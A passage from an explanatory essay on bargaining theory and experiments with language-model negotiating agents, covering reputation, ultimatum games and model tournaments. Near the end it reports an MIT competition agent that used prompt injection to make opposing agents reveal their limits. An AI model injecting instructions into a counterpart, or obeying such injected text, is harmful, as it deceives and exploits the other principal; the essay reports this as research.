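A rational seller would not gain by offering a compromise. A stubborn seller would never offer one, so the buyer would learn that she is rational, while she still could not be sure that he is. Abreu and Gul prove that when the sides can make offers in quick succession, a side known to be rational gives in almost at once to the full demand of an opponent who might be stubborn. The bargaining becomes a war of attrition, in which each side can only hold out or concede completely.

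Levin (2006), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, gives a short derivation of how fast each side concedes. Let *r* be the fraction of a deal's value that a side loses per round of waiting. Conceding now gains a share of 1 − *a*, so waiting for a short time *dt* costs *r*(1 − *a*)*dt*. If the other side concedes at a rate λ, there is a chance of λ*dt* that it does so in that time. The side that waited then gets *a* instead of 1 − *a*, a gain of 2*a* − 1. For a rational side to be willing either to wait or to concede, the cost and the expected gain must be equal:

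λ(2*a* − 1) = *r*(1 − *a*), so λ = *r*(1 − *a*)/(2*a* − 1).

With *a* = 0.8 and *r* = 0.1, each side concedes at a rate of 0.02/0.6, or one chance in 30 per round. Because either side may give in first, the first concession takes about 15 rounds on average if stubborn types are rare.

The loss from delay follows from the same balance. A rational side is always willing to concede at the start, which would gain it 12 dollars, so its expected gain from the whole contest is also 12. The two sides together expect 24 of the 60 dollars, and delay consumes the other 36, or 60% of the surplus. The general formula for the lost share is 2*a* − 1, so at demands of 36 dollars each it would be 20%. (The true loss is slightly higher, because stubborn bargainers do worse than rational ones.)

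The longer a side holds out, the more likely it is to be truly stubborn, because some of those pretending to be stubborn have already given in. If 1% of bargainers are stubborn at the start, the share among those still holding out reaches 10% after about 69 rounds and 100% after about 138. The two sides fail to agree only if both are truly stubborn, which happens with probability *z*², or once in 10,000 negotiations. Nearly all of the loss therefore comes from delay, which a count of failed deals would miss. Liang and Xu's language models also reached a deal almost every time but lost a fifth or more of the surplus to delay, even though their talks were far shorter.

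A small difference in reputation can shift most of the surplus. Suppose 4% of sellers are stubborn but only 1% of buyers are, and everything else is equal. Both sides' reputations must reach 100% at the same moment, so the buyer must concede immediately with 75% probability to catch up. A rational seller then expects to gain $39, and a rational buyer still expects $12.

Demanding less also strengthens a side's position, because the other side gives up less by conceding. If 1% of bargainers on each side are stubborn, and the buyer asks for a price of 45 dollars while the seller asks for 48, the seller concedes at once with a probability of about 60%. If only one bargainer in a million is stubborn, that probability is about 94%. When stubborn bargainers are rare but make many different demands, rational bargainers can choose which demand to imitate, and each has reason to ask for a little less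 than the other. Abreu and Gul show that the two sides' demands then become nearly compatible and the delay almost disappears. Two equally patient sides would each get about half. The 60% loss in the earlier example occurs only if neither side can imitate a stubborn bargainer with a more moderate demand.

Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) tested the model in the laboratory in *Bargaining and reputation* and found that people do imitate stubborn types. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser (2026) point out in *Reputational Spillovers* that the subjects also made more aggressive demands and stayed in conflict longer than the theory predicts.

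### Speed, copies and reputation among AI agents

These theorists had people, firms and governments in mind, so applying their models to AI agents is largely a matter of inference.

Abreu and Gul's stubborn type accurately describes an agent with a coded limit, though it looks odd as a description of a person. A few lines of code can make an agent refuse every offer below 48 dollars and accept the rest. Such agents might not be rare. If 30% of the agents on each side were truly stubborn, permanent deadlock would occur in 9% of negotiations instead of one in 10,000. An agent could also easily pretend to be stubborn, because the other side usually can't see whether a limit is in the code or only in the agent's messages.

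Faster agents would not reduce the loss from delay in this model, because the lost share, 2*a* − 1, doesn't depend on *r* or the speed of offers. Suppose a principal loses 10% of a deal's value per day and the agents exchange a message every second. With demands of 48 dollars each, they would on average hold out for 15 days, send more than a million messages and lose 60% of the surplus. Speed would help if principals paid for each message, because holding out would quickly become expensive.

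If the agents have a short deadline, such as an hour, and lose almost nothing by waiting until then, neither has a reason to concede early. The result then depends on the least each will accept at the end, as in the demand game.

Many agents will also be copies of the same model, so their choices may not be independent. In the game with commitments to 48 dollars, copies that see themselves in identical positions can't reach an equilibrium in which only one commits unless something distinguishes them, such as a convention that buyers give way. If both always made the same choice and committed 60% of the time, they would deadlock 60% of the time, compared with 36% if they chose independently. An agent that knew its choice would match the other's would have good reason to stay flexible, because two flexible agents gain 30 dollars each and two committed ones gain nothing. But under ordinary game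 theory, which treats the two choices as separate, committing is still the best response to a flexible opponent. One possible way to avoid deadlock is to make each side's commitment depend on what the other has committed to.

Some evidence suggests that having copies of the same model on both sides doesn't by itself solve the problem. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) studied cooperative games in which both players wanted to settle on the same convention. Copies of one model with different roles often failed to agree on one, and agents tended to justify the convention they had picked as the only natural one. Bargainers also want different outcomes, so they will probably find it even harder to agree.

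Language models don't seem to demand especially large shares by default. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models play a range of games and found that their average demands in bargaining mostly fell between 32% and 51% of the total. Incompatible demands may therefore come more from principals' mandates than from the models' default behavior.

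An AI agent's reputation for stubbornness could attach to its principal, to the model it runs on, or to both. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser's model is the closest existing analysis of a shared reputation. In it, a central player, such as a company, bargains with two others, such as two unions, and everyone sees every concession. The company is either stubborn in both disputes or in neither. If it gives in to one union, the other learns that it is not truly stubborn, so in equilibrium the company concedes to both at once.

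The company never gains from this link compared with negotiating separately, and it loses if its reputation for stubbornness is weaker than one union's but stronger than the other's. The company loses more by giving in when that settles both disputes, so it has more reason to hold out, and the union with the weaker reputation has to concede faster in the early stages to keep the company from giving in. But the equilibrium also shifts some of the immediate concessions from that union to the company, and the union ends up better off. If the company's reputation is at least as strong as both unions', the link makes no difference.

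A shop that uses one agent for all its customers is in a similar position to the company if those customers talk to each other. The thousands of principals who use the same model are in a different position, because they share its reputation but not one another's profits. If a seller lets her agent accept 52 dollars for the bicycle, she gets her sale, but buyers may become less willing to believe refusals from other sellers' agents that use the same model. She has no reason to consider the harm to those sellers, so a model's reputation for toughness could weaken unless buyers learned to judge each agent by its principal's record instead.

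## How people and language models answer an ultimatum

Most of the models so far assume that bargainers care only about money, which is why the bicycle's buyer accepted an ultimatum of 99 dollars. In *An Experimental Analysis of Ultimatum Bargaining* (1982), Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze had people play the ultimatum game to divide a sum of money. Many later experiments have shown that people often refuse small offers and proposers seldom make them.

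The usual human baseline is a 2004 meta-analysis by Hessel Oosterbeek, Randolph Sloof and Gijs van de Kuilen, which covers 37 studies. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) reports that proposers in those studies offered 40% of the money on average and responders refused 16% of offers. A bicycle seller who behaved like the average proposer would ask for 76 dollars, leaving the buyer 24 of the 60 dollars of surplus, and about one sale in six would fail. The refusal rate for a very low offer must be higher than 16%, since most offers in these experiments were fairly generous.

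### What a buyer gains by being ready to refuse

Suppose the seller knows that a buyer will refuse any price above 80 dollars, because he would rather go without the bicycle than let her take more than two-thirds of the surplus. She therefore asks for 80, whereas she would ask for 99 if he accepted any gain. His willingness to refuse saves him 19 dollars without his having to refuse.

It works as a commitment, though he has signed nothing and locked nothing, because he would really want to carry out the threat.

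Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt (1999) gave this dislike of unequal deals a simple formula. If a person gains *x* and the other side gains a larger amount *y*, his utility is *x* − α(*y* − *x*), where α measures how much he minds being behind. On the bicycle the seller gains 60 − *x*, so the buyer accepts only if

*x* − α(60 − 2*x*) ≥ 0, which means *x* ≥ 60α/(1 + 2α).

If α is 1, the buyer insists on a gain of at least 20 dollars, which gives the 80-dollar limit. If α is 0.25, he insists on at least 10 dollars and will pay up to 90. He never insists on more than half of the surplus, however large α is, so in this model he always accepts a price of 70 dollars.

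The protection depends on how the seller expects buyers to respond. Suppose some buyers refuse any price above 80 dollars, others accept any price that leaves them a gain, and she can't tell them apart. At a price of 80 she gains 40 dollars from every buyer, while at 99 she gains 59 dollars from each buyer who accepts. She does better with 80 as long as at least 33% of buyers would refuse 99, and the buyers who would have accepted 99 then get the lower price too.

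An agent that accepts any gain relies on other buyers to keep the price down by refusing poor offers. If such agents made up 70% of the market, the seller would ask everyone for 99, and the buyers who refuse would not get a bicycle. If she could recognise such an agent, perhaps by the model it runs on, she could charge it 99 at once and keep asking everyone else for 80. A principal can avoid this by setting a minimum share of the gain for the agent to accept, or by having it refuse poor offers at random, but only if sellers expect the agent to refuse.

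### What language models offer

By default, several leading models of early 2026 made offers similar to people's. In Affonso's tests, Anthropic's models offered between 40% and 50% of the money, and OpenAI's newest models offered less. The most capable models played each game only once against each opponent, so the figures for any single model are rough.

Fu and colleagues studied one model, GPT-5.4, in more detail in their three-stage game over 100 points. At each new stage, the opener's points kept 60% of their value and the other player's kept 40%. If both players cared only about points, the opener would need to offer just 16, by the same backward reasoning that gave a price of 94.60 dollars for the bicycle with three proposals.

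GPT-5.4 was prompted with the rules, its role and the history of the round. It offered 40 in 253 of the 260 rounds it opened. People also opened at about 40, but their offers varied much more.

Small models are far less uniform. Bin Tareaf tested 12 open-weight models that fit on a single consumer graphics card, and their average offers ranged from 20% to 60% of the money. Only one came within 5 percentage points of the human average. For the bicycle, these offers correspond to prices from 88 dollars down to 64. At 64 dollars, the seller would be giving away more than half of the surplus for no reason.

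### What language models refuse

Testing a model as a responder is harder, because in many experiments a copy of the same model makes the offers. If the copy always offers half, the experiment doesn't show how the model would respond to an offer of a tenth. Bin Tareaf avoided this by showing each model a fixed series of offers from 10 to 50 points out of 100, twenty times each. He then repeated the series, but gave the responder 40 points for refusing.

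The change corresponds to letting the buyer get an equally good bicycle elsewhere for 76 dollars. That gives him a sure gain of 24 dollars, or 40% of the surplus, so his agent should refuse any price above 76.

Only one of the 12 models, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1, handled this properly. It was the only one trained to reason before answering, and it refused offers of 10 to 37 more than 95% of the time and accepted offers of 40 and above. Qwen3-14B raised its threshold only part of the way, from 25 points to 33, and Qwen2.5-14B lowered its threshold from 33 to 10 when it should have raised it. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both versions, including 10 points when it could have had 40 by refusing. As the bicycle buyer's agent, it would have paid 94 dollars when a 76-dollar bicycle was available elsewhere. Two other models made the opposite mistake and refused nearly everything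 in the standard game, where accepting always earns more points than refusing.

None of these models is close to the leading agents of late 2026. The reasoning model's success suggests that more capable agents would do better, and it fits Liang and Xu's finding that models that don't reason before answering signed most of the loss-making contracts. But one reasoning model out of 12 is weak evidence.

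Fu and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 refused 17% to 19% of the offers below 50 points that people made to it, slightly more often than people refused such offers from each other. Its counteroffers gave the person 58 or 59 points on average and left it with 41 or 42, which were worth only about 17 after the delay. In 40 of 41 cases, its counteroffer would have left it with less than the offer it had just refused. A person who did this might be giving up points to punish an unfair offer. The model may have been imitating that behavior, or it may have failed to calculate how much the delay would reduce the value of its share.

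Some refusals may come from memory of the human experiments. Qwen3-32B had no refusal threshold in the standard game. When refusing paid 40, it refused offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which earned it 7 and 3 points less than refusing would have. That boundary is near a third of the money, where people often refuse. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most models, like people, refuse unfair splits more often after a prompt that induces sadness or disgust, and suggests that the many ultimatum experiments in their training data may be the reason. If so, a model might act differently when the same choice comes up in a chat about a used bicycle.

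### Telling a model to care only about money

Telling an agent to "maximise my money" can make it less tough in an ultimatum, although a principal might expect the opposite. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) reviews earlier studies and reports that language models refuse low offers unless told to act as purely rational maximisers. A buyer's agent with that instruction would pay 99 dollars.

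Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, measured how much a single word in the prompt can change the behavior of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. They began with the dictator game, in which one side divides the money and the other cannot refuse. With a neutral prompt, the model gave away 46.4% on average. Calling the model generous raised this to 49.1%, and calling it selfish lowered it to 22.1%.

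The researchers then compared the model's internal activity under the generous and selfish prompts, and used the difference to push the model towards generosity or selfishness while it played other games with a neutral prompt. In the ultimatum game, pushing it towards selfishness made it offer less as proposer and accept smaller offers as responder.

Telling an agent to care only about money suits a bicycle seller whose agent names the price, at least until the agent meets buyers who refuse. But it is bad for a buyer whose agent must accept or refuse that price. The buyer would do better to set a limit, such as "refuse any price above 80".

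It is unclear how far this carries over to stronger models, because nobody seems to have published a comparable test of a money-only instruction on the leading models of 2026. The closest evidence is from Liang and Xu, whose agents had each firm's profit formula in their prompts and still divided the surplus more evenly than they would in equilibrium. Giving recent models a goal stated in money evidently doesn't make them follow the textbook strategy, though these agents could make counteroffers, which the responder in an ultimatum cannot do.

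### When a person faces a machine

Refusing an unfair offer punishes the person who made it. A machine doesn't care what it loses, so one might expect people to accept any offer it makes.

Fu and colleagues divided 78 participants equally among three conditions. Participants bargained with another person, with GPT-5.4, or with GPT-5.4 under a rule that could turn its points into pay for a person. Each participant played ten rounds, one of which counted for money.

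| | Person against person | Person against AI | Person against AI whose points may pay someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average opening offer by a person | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Equal splits among 130 opening offers by people | 27 | 9 | 11 |
| Opening offers below 50 that people accepted | 85.3% | 86.0% | 97.6% |

People offered the machine less than they offered each other, but they were no more willing to accept an unequal offer from it than from a person. Nearly all of the machine's offers were 40 points. The responder could not gain by refusing 40, because even all 100 points in the next stage would be worth only 40 to them. People still refused about one in seven of these offers, even though nobody received the machine's points.

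When the machine's points could become someone's pay, people refused only 3 of its 126 unequal offers. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a refusal would now hurt another person. An earlier experiment by Ozkes and colleagues (2024) is consistent with this explanation, since people were more willing to give up money when an algorithm's earnings went to a human.

However, the payment rule was complicated. Half of the time, a participant's pay came from the earnings of an AI agent that had bargained with somebody else. The instructions did not say explicitly that points given to an AI might go to another participant, so people had to infer it, and some may have thought they would get their own opponent's points. Each condition also had only 26 people.

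This last condition is the closest to ordinary delegation, in which an agent's gains go to its principal. It suggests that a bicycle seller's agent could lose fewer sales by mentioning that it is selling for a person. But the experiment provides little evidence about harsh ultimatums, such as a price of 99 dollars that leaves the buyer less than 2%, because GPT-5.4 almost never made one. For comparison, the average human offer is 40%.

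Other experiments have found people less willing to accept offers from machines. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, cite two from 2025. Dvorak and colleagues found that people demanded a larger minimum share when a language model made the offer. Borthakur and colleagues found that people refused disadvantageous offers from an AI more often than similar offers from a human, and reported more negative feelings about them. Fu and colleagues saw no such difference, perhaps because GPT-5.4's offers were mild.

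Niszczota and Antoniou asked 1,505 Americans to rate how appropriate it was to refuse various splits in an ultimatum game, with a bonus for matching the most common answer. Participants judged a refusal by a language model acting for someone to be no less appropriate than a refusal by a human, so a buyer can let his agent refuse an offer without breaking an obvious social norm. When a language model made the offer and a person answered it, participants found refusal more appropriate than when a person made the offer, but mainly for offers above half. They considered it no more appropriate to refuse a low offer from a model than one from a person. These are opinions about a hypothetical case, and people with money at stake may act differently.

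### Accepting an offer with no surplus in it

*Information-Signaling in Pre-Trial Bargaining* (Guerra, Lavie and Turrini, 2025) seems to show the opposite, that people will let a machine take everything. In its experiment, some participants played the buyer in a legal dispute over a defective phone. The seller was a program that participants knew always made rational choices. The defect was worth either 150 or 50 points, and only the seller knew which. The seller made one settlement offer. If the buyer refused it, a trial awarded the buyer the full value of the defect and cost each side 30 points.

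When the defect was worth 150, the program offered 120. A trial would also have left the buyer with 120 (150 minus 30), but the seller would have lost 180. Settling saved 60 points, all of which went to the seller. Buyers accepted about 92% of the time.

The equivalent on the bicycle, paying the full 100 dollars, is a misleading comparison. The buyers in this experiment received 120 points, the most a trial could have given them. If the defect had been worth only 50, a trial would have left them with 20. They had nothing to gain by refusing and possibly a lot to lose. The seller's gain was also hard to see, because it was a cost avoided.

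When the defect was worth 50, the program offered 20, which again matched what a trial would yield. Buyers accepted only 13.9% of these offers. They knew that two sellers in three had the more valuable defect, so an offer of 20 looked like a bluff. A buyer who learned nothing from the offer could expect about 87 points on average from a trial. In a second version, the program backed its low offers by promising to pay a penalty to a research fund if the case went to trial. Buyers then accepted more of the low offers (19.4%) but fewer of the high ones (86%), perhaps because the high offers came without the promise and buyers wondered why.

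The 92% result shows that people will take a deal that gives the other side the whole surplus if refusing can't improve their position and the unfairness isn't obvious. Posted prices share some of these features, since shoppers rarely know what the shop paid. The experiment can't show that people accept more from machines, because no buyer dealt with a human seller.

### People, language models and Bayesian agents in the same game

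*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared how different kinds of bargainer make and answer offers under identical conditions. Its 216 human participants traded coloured chips in groups of three, much as Zhu and colleagues' participants did with AI help. Everyone valued a green chip at 50 cents, and each player had private values for the other colours, between 10 cents and a dollar. Players took turns proposing a swap, nine times in all, and the other two could only accept or refuse. Each proposal was in effect a small ultimatum, though players lost little by refusing while turns remained.

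Qian and colleagues then gave the same starting positions to groups of language models and groups of Bayesian agents, which are programs written for this game. A Bayesian agent began with every possible set of values for the other players and ruled out those that didn't fit the players' decisions. It proposed the swap with the highest expected gain for itself and accepted any swap that left it better off.

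| | Share of the greatest possible joint gain | Typical proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian agents | 74–80% | Asked for more chips than they gave, and often met refusals |
| People | 59% with three colours | About one chip for one |
| GPT-4o | 62% with three colours | Gave more chips than it asked for, and usually found a taker |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42–45% | Also gave more chips than it asked for |

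People and GPT-4o did about equally well by different methods. People made swaps that looked fair because both sides gave the same number of chips, but such swaps don't bring equal gains when the players value the colours differently. Many mentioned fairness or mutual benefit when they described their strategy, even though they were playing anonymously with strangers. The language models sometimes offered as many as five chips for one, and some of their proposals would have left them worse off. They also committed chips early and then lacked them when a better swap came along. Both models date from 2024, so their results are mostly of historical interest, and GPT-5.4's steady offers of 40 points already look quite different.

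The Bayesian agents' high total must have come from finding worthwhile swaps, which they did by learning from each refusal. Greed would not explain it, because the percentages measure what a whole group gained, and a player who takes a larger share of a swap leaves less for another player in the group.

Each kind of player also played only against its own kind. The Bayesian agents made their one-sided proposals to responders that accepted any offer that gained them something, and people might have refused many of the same proposals out of annoyance. These agents lost little by accepting any gain because, unlike the buyer in an ultimatum, each also had three turns to propose.

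## How language-model agents haggle with one another

Most haggling is more open than an ultimatum game, with both sides free to make offers, argue and walk away. Language-model agents usually reach a deal in such talks. They did so 98.9% of the time in Liang and Xu's main experiment, and in all 1,440 negotiations when Liang and Xu set the best models from three providers against each other. But copies of a small Google model told to bargain aggressively over road space failed to agree in about 69% of trials.

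A gap that wide could come from an agent's model, its prompt, or the rules of the negotiation. The experiments are easiest to interpret when only one of these changes.

### Five models with the same prompt

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) varied the model and kept the prompt and rules fixed. They held a tournament among OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and DeepSeek-V3. Each model bought from and sold to all five, including itself, over the same 600 product listings, for a total of 15,000 negotiations.

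In December 2026, Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) publicised a Yale analysis of the same size, also among five "leading" models, which it did not name. The analysis is very probably the study discussed here, since most of this study's authors work at Yale. If so, the models were more than a year old by then.

Each agent knew only its own reservation price. Some price suited both sides for 400 of the 600 listings. The seller posted an opening price, the buyer replied, and the two negotiated for up to ten rounds. Agents made and accepted offers through software commands, separately from their chat messages, so it was always clear which prices were binding. The shared prompt recommended an aggressive opening, progressively smaller concessions, and firmness about walking away. It therefore partly explains the agents' general bargaining style, but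 the differences between agents come from the models.

The table covers the listings where a deal was worthwhile and averages each model's results over its five opponents. The shares are based only on completed deals.

| Model | Share of surplus as buyer | No deal as buyer | Share of surplus as seller | No deal as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47% | 2.0% | 77% | 4.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 3.3% | 73% | 8.3% |
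| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 6.0% | 58% | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35% | about 6% | 50% | about 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 13.6% | 58% | 5.1% |

About 6% of these negotiations ended in deadlock. Although o3 took the largest share, it failed to reach a deal least often in both roles.

As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its reservation price, while the other models opened at roughly twice theirs. With a reservation price of 40 dollars for the bicycle, o3 would ask for about 122 dollars, more than the buyer would ever pay, and the others would ask for 79 to 86. Its extreme opening did little harm because o3 then came down faster than any other seller, closing an average of 55% of the remaining gap to its reservation price in each round.

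Gemini 2.5 Pro was the slowest seller to concede, at 43% per round. Its share of the surplus per sale was almost as large as o3's, but it lost nearly twice as many sales. With failed sales counted as zero, it got 67% of the surplus as a seller, compared with 74% for o3.

Yielding quickly didn't guarantee deals either. As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded 67% of its remaining room in each round, more than any other model, yet it got the smallest share of the surplus and had the most failed negotiations. Its negotiations were also the shortest, averaging 5.7 rounds, which suggests that it abandoned some of them early. It did worst when its limit was low, getting 17% of the surplus in the cheapest fifth of cases and 30% in the most expensive fifth. As a buyer, o3 got between 44% and 50% throughout.

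Bergemann and colleagues see o3's method as a form of price discrimination, in which the seller learns through haggling what each buyer will pay. As the seller, o3 took 88% of the surplus from Gemini 2.5 Flash but 68% from a copy of itself. Riley and Zeckhauser's case against haggling depends on buyers who hold out for the lower price. Against buyers that instead concede two-thirds of their room per round, haggling could earn more than a posted price, although the tournament had no posted-price sellers for comparison.

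For the 200 listings where no price suited both sides, the right result was no deal. The agents usually made no deal, except when o3 was the buyer and faced a weaker seller. Against o3, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in 11.5% of negotiations and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5%, although every agent was instructed to calculate its gain before accepting. When o3 faced a copy of itself, the seller never accepted a loss.

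### The same models with less advice

The results for o3 look different in an earlier experiment. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models buy and sell real products, such as electronics, cars and homes, in every possible pairing. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. The buyer made the first offer, and the talks could last up to 30 rounds. The prompts gave goals and limits but little advice on how to bargain.

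In this experiment, o3 again got the best prices, both as a buyer and as a seller. But as a seller it closed fewer deals than average at every level of the buyer's budget, so its high rate of agreement in the other tournament was not a fixed trait. The advice to concede in steps or the seller's right to name the first price may explain the difference. A public retail price also leaves a seller less room to open very high and then come down.

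Other models in Bergemann and colleagues' tournament show the trade-off between profit per sale and number of sales that o3 avoided. GPT-4o-mini made the most profit per sale but completed few sales. GPT-3.5 and the smaller Qwen models completed many sales at thin margins. GPT-4.1 had the highest total profit, about 13 times that of GPT-3.5, because it did reasonably well on both.

The choice of selling model affected the discount more than the choice of buying model. The average discount varied by only 2.6 percentage points across buyers when GPT-3.5 was the seller, but by 14.9 points across sellers when GPT-3.5 was the buyer. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, the gap between the best and worst models was almost as large for buyers as for sellers, so this asymmetry may also depend on the rules.

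### Budgets that agents exceed or reveal

Zhu, Sun and colleagues gave the buyer one of five budgets, ranging from 120% of the retail price down to 80% of the wholesale cost. At the lowest budget, no price suits both sides, so the buyer's agent should give up.

Buyer agents exceeded their budgets in 11.8% of cases with Qwen2.5-7B and 6.3% with GPT-3.5. More capable models did so less often, but o3 and o4-mini still went over budget in nearly 3% of cases, whereas the older and cheaper GPT-4o-mini did so in 0.4%. Stanford HAI's *the art of the automated negotiation* describes one of these purchases, in which the buyer wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone that normally cost $1,000 and the agent agreed to pay $900.

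Sellers made the matching mistake of accepting less than the wholesale cost, even though every seller's prompt explicitly prohibited this. The rates ranged from 0.3% for o4-mini to 7.9% for Qwen2.5-7B, which sold below cost almost 18.5% of the time when the buyer's budget was below cost.

When the budget was at or above the retail price, buyers tended to accept the first price within it, despite instructions to get the lowest price possible. Their discounts were nearly 9 percentage points smaller than those of buyers with tight budgets. Part of that gap is probably mechanical, because a buyer whose budget is below the retail price needs a discount to stay within it.

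Some weaker agents with large budgets paid more than the retail price. This often happened after the seller asked for the buyer's budget and the agent revealed it, despite a prompt instruction to keep it private unless disclosure was necessary. The seller then used the budget as its new asking price.

These results give a principal a reason to understate their limit. A bicycle buyer who would pay up to 100 dollars might tell such an agent to stop at 80, both to make it bargain harder and to limit the damage if it reveals the number. As with other tough mandates, the lower limit makes deadlock more likely.

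Zhu, Sun and colleagues also found that some buyer agents kept asking for a lower price after the seller had named its lowest, until the 30-round limit ended the talks. They call this deadlock, but it was most common at low budgets, when often no deal was possible. It mainly affected weaker models, again including Qwen2.5-7B. A seller's "final price" evidently has little effect on such an agent, which neither accepts the ultimatum nor leaves. The seller's agent could end the talks itself, but only if its instructions and the marketplace's rules allow it.

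### Sellers that give the surplus away

People bargaining over a single price often meet in the middle. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared four small OpenAI models with existing data on people in the same negotiation over a house. The asking price was 240,000 dollars. The seller would accept as little as 225,000, and the buyer would pay as much as 235,000, but each knew only their own limit. The researchers ran 100 negotiations for each model, with one copy as the buyer and another as the seller.

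People settled at a median price of $230,000, which splits the surplus evenly. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini settled at $225,000, which gives the buyer the entire surplus. The median was about $226,300 for o4-mini and $228,500 for GPT-4.1-nano.

The weakness seems to lie with the sellers, who often revealed the lowest price they would accept early on, against their instructions. Shah and colleagues also fault the buyers for failing to assert themselves, but the buyers' offers centred on 225,000 with every model, which is the best price a buyer could get from this seller.

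The researchers also measured when each side conceded, using an index that is near 0 if concessions come steadily and near 1 if they come in one short burst. Human buyers scored 0.64, while the models' buyers scored between 0.01 and 0.39. The models' sellers scored between 0.56 and 0.74, closer to the human sellers' 0.72. A model could therefore time its concessions much as a person does and still end up at a much worse price.

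A good negotiator asks for more when the other side is under pressure. Shah and colleagues tested this by giving one or both sides a better or worse alternative and more or less time. The price hardly changed. GPT-4o-mini kept settling at or near 225,000, whichever side was stronger. When the prompts also described the house and its neighbourhood, GPT-4.1-nano settled at 235,000 in most of the scenarios, including one in which the seller was weak. These models had the relevant facts in their prompts but didn't use them to make better offers. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) makes the related argument that a language-model negotiator can understand the other side and still lack a strategy.

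*TERMS-Bench* (2026) is designed to distinguish how well an agent judges its counterpart from how well it bargains. In its price negotiations, the evaluator can see the counterpart's private limits and the program that controls it, but the agent can't. If the agent makes a poor offer, the evaluator can check whether the agent misjudged the counterpart or judged it correctly and bargained badly. Among 13 agents, the leading models closed nearly all the available deals but differed in how much surplus they got, how well they used the counterpart's hints, how accurate their beliefs were and how well they followed the rules.

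Shah and colleagues conclude that better models don't negotiate better, but they tested only four small models from one company, which is too few to support such a general claim. In Zhu, Sun and colleagues' experiment, larger Qwen2.5 models got better prices in both roles, across sizes from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, used scenarios adapted from negotiation courses for business students and found that a leading agent did at least as well as students with that training. Extra software to guide the agents' reasoning about the other side helped weaker models a lot but leading ones only a little.

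Shah and colleagues' results for the models also come only from negotiations between copies of the same model. Liang and Xu point out that only a match between different models shows which one's tendencies are stronger. A seller that gives everything away to its copy might do better against a buyer that makes a higher opening offer.

### One model with hundreds of prompts

The largest experiment on prompts was a competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025). Over two rounds, 278 participants from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for 451 negotiating agents. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini at a low randomness setting, so differences in results came mainly from the prompts.

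Each agent negotiated twice with every other agent in each exercise, for a total of 180,098 negotiations. In some exercises they haggled only over the price of a used table or chair. In others they negotiated a rental or employment contract with several terms. The two sides cared about different terms, so both could gain by trading concessions. Vaccaro and colleagues judged the agents on their own gain, the joint gain, the impression they left on the other side and how few messages they needed.

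GPT-4.5 then rated each prompt from 0 to 100 on warmth (friendliness and empathy) and on dominance (assertiveness and a focus on one's own interests). A prompt could score high on both.

Warm agents gained more on average than cold ones, in both sales and contract negotiations, because they made more deals. Many participants had assumed that a ruthless agent would do best, according to MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*. In contract negotiations that ended in agreement, however, Vaccaro and colleagues found that warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones.

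A friendly agent can earn more than a harsh one by closing more sales. Suppose a friendly agent selling a bicycle gains 30 dollars per sale and sells nine times in ten, while a harsh one gains 34 and sells three times in four. The friendly agent averages 27 dollars per attempt and the harsh one 25.50. The size of this advantage depends on what the agents get if they don't reach a deal. In the competition, an agent got nothing from a failed sale and 500 points, out of a possible 3,500, from a failed contract. An agent with a good alternative would lose less by being harsh.

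Dominant agents got better terms when they reached a deal. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that dominant agents also caused more impasses, but part of the evidence is indirect. Dominant agents had longer conversations, and longer conversations ended without a deal more often. In the sales, where only the price was at stake, dominant agents still did better on average, even counting the negotiations that failed.

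Warmth and dominance did not interact significantly. An agent can apparently thank the other side, ask it questions and still hold out on price, so principals who want a firm agent don't need to give it a hostile tone.

These results are correlations, since people chose their own prompts, and those who asked for warmth may also have written better instructions in other ways. The furniture was also imaginary, and a person who needed the chair might have told the agent to compromise sooner. The agents had no memory of earlier meetings, so a harsh agent had no reputation to lose.

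Two other agents stood out for methods that had little to do with tone. One, "Inject+Voss", used prompt injection, writing messages that the other agent mistook for instructions. It got its opponents to reveal the offers they were prepared to make, then answered any worse offer by asking "how am I supposed to do that?" It was among the best at claiming value, but nearly nine in ten agents left a better impression. The other, which earned the most points in contracts, worked out its goals, price range and walk-away point before each negotiation and kept this analysis hidden. It also left the second-best impression of any agent.

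The MIT results show that prompts matter but can't show how much they matter compared with the choice of model. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), where agents traded employees' books, the model mattered more than the instructions.

### Two aggressive agents and one road

Prompts made the most difference in an experiment with unusual rules, reported in *Sharing the Road* (Zhou, Chen and Li, 2026). An agent for self-driving cars bargained with one for human drivers over how to share a road. Both ran on Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model from Google.

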